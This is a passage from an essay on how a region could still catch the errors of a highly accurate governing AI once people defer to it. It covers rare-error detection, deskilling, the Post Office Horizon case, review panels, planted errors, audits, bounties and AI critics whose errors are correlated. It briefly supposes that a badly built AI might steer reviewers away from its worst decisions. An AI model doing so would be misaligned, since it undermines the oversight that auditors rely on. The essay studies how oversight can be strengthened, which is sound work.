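If these users were deferring, their deference was hardly calibrated. A chatbot that has been given one side of a quarrel has no track record on who was to blame, and because of the credentials problem it's hard to see how it could get one. But the study measured only a risk, and conversation logs can't show whether anyone's values changed or whether the user would have reached the same verdict alone. The approval ratings are the most worrying result, because if people prefer answers that replace their own judgment, training a system to please them will produce more of those answers, even if nobody intends it.

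### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Someone who checks a very accurate AI is looking for errors that rarely occur, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners, and it has been hard to reduce.

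*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found no reliable change in people's ability to tell a target from a harmless object when targets were rare. Instead, people changed how much evidence they wanted before reporting a target. This shift was very large, at about 1.8 standard deviations, but publication bias may have inflated it, since smaller studies tended to report larger shifts.

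Some of this shift is what calibrated deference requires. Suppose a share p of the AI's decisions are mistakes, and let L be how many times likelier a reviewer's evidence is if a decision is a mistake than if it isn't. A reviewer who wants to keep the expected cost of her own errors low should report a mistake when

L > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If both kinds of error are equally bad and half of the decisions are mistakes, a reviewer should report a suspected mistake whenever L is above 1. If one decision in 100 is a mistake, L has to be above 99, and if one in 1,000 is, above 999. The nurse's disagreement has an L of about 2.3, so at either of these lower rates she is right to say nothing. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer facing one mistake in 100 should report it whenever L is above 1. A screener looking for bombs is in roughly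 that position, and is supposed to stop far more bags than contain one. The low-prevalence effect does harm in jobs like this, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

Feedback makes the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues found that people who learned after every picture whether they had been right became more reluctant to report a target than people who got no feedback, probably because they were repeatedly and correctly told that there had been nothing to find. Summaries after a block of pictures had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on summaries came from a single publication. The auditors' yearly report on the AI is closer to a summary, so it may discourage reviewers less than constant confirmation would.

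Rarity has the opposite effect in some tasks where people sort items into categories instead of searching for them. Without feedback, people start to count milder cases as examples of whatever has become rare. Reviewers who did this would report smaller and smaller faults as the AI's serious ones disappeared, so the auditors would still receive many complaints. Caruso and colleagues report that this pattern doesn't reliably occur in searches.

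None of these people were checking an AI's budget, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one, that the effect applies to a governing AI. The nearest evidence is from mammograms. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes how computer aids help people find rare cancers when the aids are accurate, but lead to more misses and more false alarms when they fail.

A better AI would therefore probably make each remaining error harder to spot, but the total number of errors that get through could still fall. If reviewers check 10,000 decisions by an AI that gets 1,000 wrong, and they miss 10 percent of the errors, 100 go undetected. If its successor gets only 100 wrong but reviewers miss 30 percent of those, 30 go undetected. (The miss rates are invented.) The region is better off with the successor, although reviewers are three times as likely to miss any given error.

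### What happens to people's own skill

Even someone who defers exactly as much as she should might gradually lose the ability to notice mistakes. Most evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, where an AI can mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 that the same doctors did without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

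This could be a loss of skill or attention, but it could also have another cause. The study wasn't randomised, and the centres were examining nearly twice as many patients in the second period because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed up appointments. Doctors who used the AI in that period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, down from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced. That difference could be chance, but it may mean that the patients or the working conditions had changed. The number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed about the same. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats the result as an early signal and found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way.

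A later trial found no loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured the share of colonoscopies in which 13 Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away.

| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
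|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement with the AI was statistically reliable. Some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change. Training with an AI may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had learned with an AI later performed better colonoscopies, though they studied only six doctors.

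Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two main studies may both be right. The Polish doctors worked without the AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so the effect may be temporary. That would reassure hospitals more than the nurse's region, which has no plan to switch its AI off and whose nurses have stopped doing the task themselves. The doctors in both studies still performed every colonoscopy, so neither study shows what happens to people who no longer make budget decisions or visit patients at home.

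A small drop in the objectors' accuracy would make their pooled objections much weaker evidence. In the earlier example, when five people who were each right 80 percent of the time objected, the AI was about as likely to be wrong as right. If each were right 70 percent of the time, the chance that the AI was wrong would be only 6.5 percent, even if their errors were still independent.

### People who ignore good advice

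There is also plenty of evidence that people defer too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. If people treat a governing AI this way, they may stop trusting it as soon as the auditors publish its 2 mistakes in 100, in which case premise 3 would matter very little.

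Experts seem especially reluctant to defer. Agarwal and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. The radiologists also treated the AI's predictions and their own judgment as more independent than they were. The experienced doctors in Norway got no measurable benefit from the AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked it, and several found its sound alerts annoying, but these doctors may also have had little room to improve. Kunar reports in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) that few people chose to see a computer's hints on a mammogram when they had the option. A joint statement by radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, warns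 about both too much trust and too little.

Surveys also find a good deal of distrust of AI, but this distrust is a poor predictor of what people do. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, reported that only 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems. Yet about two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. People can distrust AI in general and still accept a particular answer, especially when checking it would take a long time.

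These results may mean that people rely too much on AI when they have no firm answer of their own and too little when they do. The radiologists in Munich fit this interpretation fairly well, but the very experienced ones in the mammography study don't, since wrong suggestions misled them badly. If this interpretation is roughly right, it is mildly good news, because the people whose objections are most valuable would be the last to stop objecting. They would sometimes be wrong to resist, and patients could suffer if they acted on their own opinion, but not if they only reported it.

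Experts' resistance is reassuring only if they have good reason for their confidence, but the governing AI is supposed to be far better than they are. Their resistance must also be selective, since a doctor who rejects all AI advice helps the auditors no more than a local resident who thinks no AI should set budgets.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

For years, the British Post Office dismissed many people's reports of errors in its accounting system. It began installing the system, called Horizon and supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Most branches were run by sub-postmasters, self-employed people whom the Post Office held responsible for any money missing from their accounts. Soon Horizon showed shortfalls that some of them couldn't explain.

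The sub-postmasters did complain. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000, and when she followed its instructions the shortfall doubled. Lee Castleton, in Bridlington, rang it 91 times. Many sub-postmasters later said that the Post Office had told them nobody else was having the problem. Some paid the missing money out of their savings. Some signed off accounts they knew to be wrong because they couldn't otherwise reopen the branch the next morning, and this exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

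When the disputes reached court, the law presumed that the computer was in order unless there was evidence that it wasn't. This was an old common-law presumption that courts fell back on after Parliament repealed section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 in 1999. Section 69 had required anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal trial in England and Wales to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended repeal in 1997. It thought the requirement burdensome and expected most computer errors either to be obvious or to come from data typed in wrongly.

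A defendant can rebut the presumption, and if she produces evidence of a fault, the prosecution has to prove that the system was reliable. But a sub-postmaster saw only her own branch's figures, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs and the complaints from other branches. In 2007 a civil judge decided that Horizon had been working properly and that Castleton's shortfall was real. Castleton, who had represented himself, owed more than £300,000 in costs and went bankrupt. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. A Post Office lawyer wrote afterwards that he hoped her case would discourage other defendants from blaming Horizon.

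Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. The complaints became harder to dismiss when people compared them. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters, and Alan Bates, who had lost his own branch, helped found a campaign group. He and 554 others later sued the Post Office. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled in the High Court that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that the original version was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied.

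The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change how criminal courts treat evidence from software. The presumption still applied when the call for evidence closed that April.

The Horizon case fits the argument because people discounted objections one at a time. A judge or manager considering a single sub-postmaster had one person's word against a system that handled millions of transactions, most of them correctly. Carelessness or theft seemed the likelier explanation, just as the nurse thinks she is more likely to be wrong than the AI. A few hundred such people, most with no previous record, should have been strong evidence against the system. But anyone who treated each conviction as one more thief caught would have counted the same cases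 as evidence that Horizon worked. The case also supports premise 4, because sub-postmasters who knew nothing about software knew things about their own tills that the system had got wrong.

In other respects the Horizon case fits the argument badly. Nobody had shown Horizon to be more accurate than the people accused on its evidence, so premise 2 was false. The courts relied on it too much, and the presumption encouraged this by letting them trust it by default, without seeing a track record. The case also involved concealment, so it isn't an example of errors that persist without manipulation. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, found that Post Office employees had known, or should have known, that the original system could make errors, while the organisation maintained that its data was always accurate. When Hamilton agreed to plead guilty to false accounting, the Post Office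 made clear that it wouldn't accept a plea that blamed the computer.

Premise 3 fails too, because most of the sub-postmasters never deferred. Some wondered at first whether they had made a mistake with an unfamiliar machine, but many went on objecting for twenty years because they knew they hadn't taken the money. The nurse doesn't know in the same way whether the region should have kept the home visits.

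## Ways to follow the AI and still find its errors

Even if all four premises are true, premise 3 applies only to people who have already deferred. An auditor could have asked the nurse for her opinion before she thought about the AI's record. Auditors could collect impressions this way from everyone in a region, while people still acted on the AI's answer. Whether this finds the errors depends on how many impressions the auditors need and how carefully people form them.

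### What a panel of reviewers can find

Suppose an AI gets one of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong. A reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time makes the same decisions without seeing the AI's answers, and disagrees with it on about 201. Auditors who recheck only those decisions have an 80 percent chance of finding the error, with a fifth of the rechecks needed to cover all 1,000. This is four times as efficient as rechecking at random, but it still takes about 250 rechecks on average to find one error.

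Now take the earlier panel of 25 such reviewers with independent errors, where the auditors recheck a decision only if at least 15 of them object. If q is the chance that any one reviewer objects, then

P(at least 15 object) = the sum, for k from 15 to 25, of C(25, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)²⁵⁻ᵏ

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of 25. For the wrong decision q is 0.8, and the sum is 99.4 percent. For a correct decision q is 0.2, and the sum is about 1 in 74,000. So the panel almost certainly catches the error, and there is only about a 1.4 percent chance of a false alarm anywhere in the 1,000 decisions.

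But this takes 25,000 reviews, which would cost £250,000 at half an hour each and £20 an hour. If a wrong budget line costs the region £20,000, as in the earlier example, nobody should spend £250,000 to find one. Rechecking all 1,000 lines at £500 each would cost only twice as much.

The auditors can save nearly three-quarters of the reviews by putting each decision to one reviewer at a time. They could clear a decision once the reviewers who agree with the AI are four ahead, and recheck it once the objectors are eight ahead. A correct decision then needs about seven reviews on average, and the total is about 6,700 reviews, or £67,000. The panel catches the error slightly more often than before, and false alarms stay about as rare. This is still too much to pay to catch one £20,000 mistake, but it would be well worth paying if the AI made 20 mistakes in 1,000, or if one mistake could close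 a hospital.

Correlated errors are a bigger problem for the panel than its cost. Suppose 5 percent of questions are misleading and only one reviewer in five gets them right, while reviewers are right about 83 percent of the time on the rest. Each reviewer still averages 80 percent, but the panel of 25 now raises about 50 false alarms, nearly all on the misleading questions, and its chance of catching the AI's error falls to 95 percent. If half of the AI's errors are on questions that mislead people in the same way, the panel misses about half of all the AI's errors.

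It takes surprisingly little correlation to do this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a formula from survey statistics for the number of independent votes that k correlated voters are worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the voters always err together. Although φ is only about 0.12 in the example, the 25 reviewers are equivalent to about 6.5 independent ones, and a thousand would be equivalent to about 8.4.

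### Asking people before they see the AI's answer

The panel works only if its members don't know what the AI said. Psychologists who study advice have a standard procedure for this, and *More Isn't Always Better* used it. Participants made a prediction and rated their confidence in it, read the AI's prediction, then decided again. The researchers compared the two answers to measure how much the advice had influenced people. A region could use the same steps, sending the first answer to the auditors and acting on the final one.

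Most of the evidence on asking first concerns a different aim, making people rely on AI less. Designers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a feature that makes users stop and think, such as asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), such methods have reduced over-reliance in one-off decisions more dependably than explanations have, but three of them failed in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers found forcing functions made over-reliance worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which the methods that reduced over-reliance most were often those that people found frustrating or cumbersome.

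These failures matter less here. The researchers wanted people's final decisions to improve, so a method failed if people gave in to the AI anyway. The auditors need only the answer the nurse gave beforehand, and they still have it if she then gives in, as she should under the premises.

This works only if the reviewer tries to judge the case herself. If she knows that the AI's answer will prevail, she has little reason to spend half an hour on it, and a guess made in ten seconds adds noise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists asking for an independent judgment first among the known remedies for rubber-stamping, as well as making people document their reasons whether they agree or disagree. Written reasons would at least show auditors which reviewers had read the file.

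A subtler problem is that people learn what the AI tends to say. Someone who has carried out its budgets for ten years may answer by predicting its answer, without noticing. Her agreement is then not independent of the AI's view, even though she answered first. Also, nobody could have told the auditors in advance how many patients would ignore the telephone. The auditors would have to ask again after the checks began, and ask what the nurse had seen as well as what she thought of the decision.

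### Planting errors

Real errors are so rare that staff who see the AI's answers as they work are usually right not to report a doubt. Weapons in luggage are also rare, so airports use threat image projection. The software inserts a pre-recorded image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and immediately tells the screener whether she caught it. Screeners see many more threats than they otherwise would, and their employer can measure how many they find.

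Auditors could do the same with the governing AI by altering 50 of the 1,000 answers that reviewers see. With the one real error, 51 answers are then wrong. When a reviewer who is right 80 percent of the time disagrees with an answer, the chance that it is wrong rises from 0.4 percent to about 18 percent. She no longer has to act against her better judgment to report a doubt, because the report now has a fair chance of catching a wrong answer.

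Planting errors also lets the auditors estimate how many real errors are left. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, they are finding about 80 percent. If they catch 8 real errors as well, the budget probably had about 10, so about two remain.

That estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large library of threats representative of what screeners must detect, and enough pooled data for reliable statistics. Airports can build such a library because everyone knows what a gun looks like, but nobody has a library of the mistakes that a governing AI makes and people overlook. The AI's confirmed mistakes are a biased sample because they are the ones somebody found. Reviewers might therefore become very good at spotting swapped figures without ever learning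 to ask about deaf patients.

Planted errors are better as a test of the reviewers. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study that used them to show that screeners with a heavy workload began to miss more after ten minutes, with the decline then accelerating. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) discusses similarly testing the people whom the EU's AI Act makes responsible for oversight, by watching whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. The alternative it describes is a checklist confirming, among other things, that somebody has told the overseers about their tendency to trust AI too much, but an overseer could pass that check and still not report a problem.

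*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for such tests in science. The testers first establish the right answer independently and keep a verified copy, and only then introduce one known error. A region would have to add a step to remove the error before anyone acts on it. To avoid deceiving reviewers, it should also tell them that some of the answers are false, though not which ones.

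### Checking a random sample

Random audits don't require anyone to object, but they are a poor way to find a particular mistake. If the auditors pick 50 of the 1,000 decisions at random and recheck them, they have a 5 percent chance of finding the one error. The panel with shared misconceptions also led to about 50 rechecks, but it found the error 95 percent of the time.

Audits are still needed because a panel of reviewers can't report errors it misses. If the auditors recheck only decisions that people objected to, they will never learn about errors that the AI and the reviewers share. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the person agreed with the AI, to catch rubber-stamping. Auditors could use the same sample to measure how often both were wrong, provided that they judge by later events and not by their own opinion, which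 may contain the same misconception.

Judging decisions by later events takes care, because a bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was bad. If the AI gives each of 200 patients a 10 percent chance of going back into hospital, about 20 of them should go back, and their readmissions aren't mistakes. But suppose auditors check another 200 patients with the same forecast, all of whom live alone, and find that 40 went back. That is far too many to be chance, so the auditors have found an error in the AI's forecasts for people who live alone, even though nobody suspected one.

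However, they can only find errors in groups they think to check, and only after the patients have been readmitted. The outcome of a decision about where to build a hospital may not be known for twenty years, and by then the region will have replaced the AI several times.

### Appointed critics and sincere dissenters

If nobody disagrees with the AI any more, the region could pay someone to do so. The Catholic Church used to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against making someone a saint, and management books recommend that boards appoint one too. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has spent much of her career studying whether this works.

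Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered how much compensation somebody should receive and learned that two other people also favoured a low figure. Sometimes a third person argued for a high one. In one condition this was the third person's real opinion, and in another the experimenter had asked for someone to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written the arguments in advance, so they were identical in both conditions. Afterwards participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted how many were the participants' own and how many repeated what somebody else had said.

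Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison with sincere dissenters, the devil's advocate mostly led people to shore up the view they already held. This might have happened because participants didn't know what the advocate really thought, so the researchers tested three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group didn't know, one who was known to disagree with the assigned position, and one who was known to agree with it. Sincere dissenters did better than all three, as measured by the number and quality of the solutions people came up with.

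In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. They have to think about what a sincere opponent says, because she might change her mind or theirs. But this doesn't easily explain why an assigned advocate who really held the view also did worse. Perhaps people use the assignment as an excuse to stop listening.

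A nurse who no longer trusts her own impression can honestly report, "I would have kept the visits, but I expect the AI is right," but this may do as little to make her colleagues think as a devil's advocate's speech. The same view would prompt more thought coming from someone who hasn't yet seen the AI's answer and still believes what they are saying, which is another reason to ask people for their views before showing them the answer.

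However, the experiments measured how much a dissenter makes *other people* think, and an auditor doesn't need inspiration to recheck a line. An appointed critic can also search for failures instead of arguing. The researchers who beat the Go program KataGo looked for positions it would get wrong, without disputing its ordinary play. Critics who work this way don't have to believe that any particular answer is mistaken, only that some answer is, and under premise 4 that belief is true.

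### Paying for proven errors

A region could also offer a reward to anyone who proves that a decision was wrong, as software companies do for security flaws. This gets around premise 3, because a person needn't believe the AI is wrong to try for the reward on the chance that it is. The case for this rests on arithmetic, since nobody has tried it on a governing AI.

If someone is right in one of every 250 disagreements with the AI, and writing up each one takes an hour worth £20, they break even with a reward of £5,000 for each error they find. The region can afford that reward for a £20,000 mistake, but it can't afford to recheck 250 claims at £500 each, which would cost £125,000 for every error found.

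It could ask each claimant for a £500 deposit and keep the money if the claim fails. Someone with only a contrary opinion would then need a reward of about £130,000 to make the bet worthwhile, so she would again keep quiet. The nurse in the earlier example, who reported that a third of her patients never pick up, had a 23 percent chance of being right and would need less than £1,800. A reward with a deposit therefore encourages only people who have noticed something to make a claim. That may be the right result when rechecks are expensive, and the auditors can get bare opinions more cheaply from a panel.

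Rewards have a worse weakness when somebody profits from the flaw. A supplier who makes £2 million a year from bids that the AI overrates won't report the flaw for a few thousand pounds. A rival who lost those contracts might report it if the bids are public. Rewards also encourage people to look for errors they can easily prove, such as a miscounted ambulance, rather than errors that are harder to prove, such as a service that slowly gets worse for people who rarely complain.

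### Other AIs as critics

Human review would take 25,000 half-hours, whereas a second AI could review every decision overnight. Suppose the second AI is as accurate as the governing AI but repeats 60 percent of its mistakes (an invented figure). Over 10,000 decisions, each AI makes 10 mistakes, and six are the same. They disagree on eight decisions, and the governing AI is wrong on four of those. Rechecking all eight costs £4,000 and finds four errors costing £80,000. No human method in this section comes close to that return, and a region that didn't use AI critics would be wasting money.

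Two large studies in 2025 found that language models' errors are strongly correlated. One of them, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Across 71 models, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance with three wrong options. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

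Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two very good models agree most of the time simply because both are right. If two independent models are each right 90 percent of the time, both will be right or both wrong on 82 percent of questions. The measure counts only agreement beyond that level, and by this measure models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. The models in both studies are old by now, but if errors converge as accuracy rises, the problem is unlikely to have gone away in newer, more accurate models.

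Kohli's results from May 2026 are consistent with this. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, with the majority of 100 human annotators as the standard. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Together, the models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions, so people aren't independent either, but they seem to differ from one another more than the models do. Adding models hardly helps, since even an unlimited number as correlated as these nine would be equivalent to only about 2.6 votes.

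Majority voting can be less accurate than using the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5 percent. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions. That is encouraging for auditors, because even if the majority is wrong, they need only one model to disagree to know where to look.

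In Kohli's data, the nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on about 9 percent of those. On the other 681, the majority was wrong about 37 percent of the time. Rechecking only the split decisions would catch about nine in ten of the majority's mistakes, but it would require rechecking about two-thirds of the items. A governing AI and its critics would split much less often, so there would be fewer decisions to recheck, but this method could not distinguish the mistakes they all shared from correct answers.

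The choice of critic matters more than the number of critics. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. They also found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers improved more when the two were less alike. So a somewhat less accurate AI, built by different developers from different training data, could be a better critic than one that closely resembles the governing AI. The region would have to pay to keep it different, because developers who all aim for accuracy seem to end up with models that make similar mistakes.

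### An AI that asks for objections

So far the auditors have looked for errors without the governing AI's knowledge, but an accurate reasoner also has reason to seek independent evidence. In the earlier example, the five objectors should lower the AI's confidence in its answer from 99.9 percent to about 49 percent. An AI that aims at good budgets should therefore seek objections whenever the likely improvement is worth more than the objectors' time.

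People can also use the AI's confidence to choose which decisions to check. Suppose the AI is 99.99 percent sure of 990 of its 1,000 decisions and 91 percent sure of the other ten. If it is well calibrated, about nine-tenths of its errors are among those ten. Having a panel of 25 review only those ten takes 250 reviews instead of 25,000. The reviewers' opinions also count for more on those ten, because the AI is more likely to be wrong than right if objectors outnumber supporters by two.

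Asking for facts may be more useful still. The nurse kept quiet about the unanswered calls because she assumed the AI had allowed for them. If the AI published its main assumptions beside each budget line, she would read "5 percent of patients will not answer the telephone" and know that this was false for her patients. She could say so without doubting the AI's judgment. The AI could also ask her how many of her patients pick up. The question would show that the AI doesn't already have this figure, which removes her main reason for keeping quiet.

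When an AI chooses which of its decisions people review, it can't flag mistakes it doesn't suspect. The Go program KataGo, for example, was confident in the positions it lost. A badly built AI may also steer reviewers away from its worst decisions, even if no one intended it to. Reviewers therefore need a random sample of its decisions, chosen without the AI's involvement.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its AI, Claude, to have. Anthropic accepts that people may depend on an AI as they depend on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, without being able to check what it tells them. But it wants this to happen in a setting where "human trust in AIs is suitably responsive to whether this trust is warranted", and it wants Claude to help create such a setting.

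This is a good aim, but it wouldn't help the nurse, because her trust is already responsive in this way. She relies on the AI because its record is good, and she would stop if the auditors reported a bad year. Premises 1 and 2 describe a population of people like her. Another passage in the constitution comes closer to the problem. Anthropic points out that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect on society. It wants Claude to foster independent thinking and avoid making people's views more alike. If people thought independently before deferring, the auditors could collect their own judgments.

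These aims don't show how Claude behaves. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany criticizes Anthropic for saying little about how it uses the constitution in training, and for avoiding the question of what happens when Claude's loyalty to the company conflicts with building trust. A governing AI could face a sharp form of that conflict, because its developer markets it on its record and each objection it invites might damage that record.

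### Keeping skills that people no longer use

Almost all of these methods assume that some people could do the AI's job reasonably well. A region that follows its AI for twenty years may no longer have such people. The colonoscopy studies can't show how much skill people lose when they stop doing the work altogether. The table shows how a loss of accuracy would affect the panel of 25, assuming that errors are independent and that a recheck still requires 15 objections.

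| Each reviewer's accuracy | Chance of catching a wrong decision | False alarms per 1,000 correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.4% | 0.01 |
| 70% | 90% | 1.8 |
| 60% | 59% | 34 |

A panel of reviewers who are right 70 percent of the time, as the nurses were, is still useful. If the reviewers are right 60 percent of the time, the panel misses two errors in five.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* replies that having to watch for reasons not to defer maintains experts' skills, but those reasons may not turn up for years. A stronger reply is that reviewing is itself practice. A reviewer who commits to an answer on a real case, then sees the AI's answer, and later learns what happened gets feedback she can learn from. Planted errors give her more of that feedback. If her skill declines anyway, her results on the planted errors will show it, and the region will know how far to discount her judgment.

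This reply conflicts with the attempts to save money. In a region with 500 nurses, 25,000 reviews a year give each nurse 50 cases. If the AI picks out ten doubtful decisions a year and sends only those to a panel, each nurse reviews one case every two years, which is too few to stay in practice. To keep nurses in practice, the region would have to pay for more reviews than it needs to find this year's errors.

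It could also keep home visits in a few randomly chosen districts. The nurses there would go on learning which patients can't manage a telephone, and the auditors would get the comparison group they need. Patients in those districts would probably get the worse service, and somebody would have to justify that to them. The justification is the same as for a medical trial, and it likewise weakens as evidence for the new treatment accumulates.

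Some knowledge doesn't depend on practice, such as a patient's knowledge that he can't hear the telephone. The objection is therefore strongest against panels and appointed critics, which depend on expert judgment, and weakest against methods that collect facts from people's own lives.

### Errors about values

Several of these methods stop working when the AI has the facts right but the priorities wrong. Audits against outcomes can't settle whether saving £2 million was worth 40 readmissions. Rewards for proving an error don't help, because nobody can prove this kind. Auditors can plant only moral errors they already recognise, such as a plan to leave dying patients alone at night. Other AIs may not catch these errors either, since their developers may have trained them on similar books and to please similar customers. Without known correct answers, no one can measure how much the AIs' errors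 overlap.

Recording people's judgments before they hear the AI's still works, and matters more. According to *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), earlier studies found that AI advice shifts people's moral judgments even when the advice is inconsistent, and that people look less closely at an AI's reasoning when they agree with its conclusion. So a nurse who hears the AI's view of the 40 readmissions first may give the auditors a slightly altered copy of it, and a nurse who agrees with the AI's conclusion may miss its bad reasoning.

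By choosing to save £2 million and accept 40 readmissions, the AI has in effect treated avoiding one readmission as worth less than £50,000. The auditors can ask nurses and patients for their own figure before telling them this one. If most say £80,000, the AI isn't necessarily mistaken, since a majority can be wrong about values and often has been. But the region has learned that its budget rests on a priority that most of these people don't share.

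People who follow the AI can also check whether its answers are consistent. If the AI values a readmission at £50,000 when the patient is 40 and at £20,000 when he is 80, someone can ask it why. It may have a good reason, but if it has none, at least one of the figures is wrong.

Sincere dissenters are also more useful here, because there is little way to settle a disagreement about values except by arguing. Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to treat ethics as an open inquiry and to take moral intuitions seriously as data, even when nobody can justify them systematically. By that standard, a nurse's sense that there is something cruel about the telephone checks is evidence the AI should hear, even if the nurse can't explain it.

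The auditors can pass such a disagreement to whoever has the right to decide, since rechecking the line can't settle it. They can include the AI's forecasts and the figure people gave before they heard the AI's. If the region then votes for £80,000 a readmission, the AI can redo the budget with that figure, and everyone can defer to it about the telephones again.
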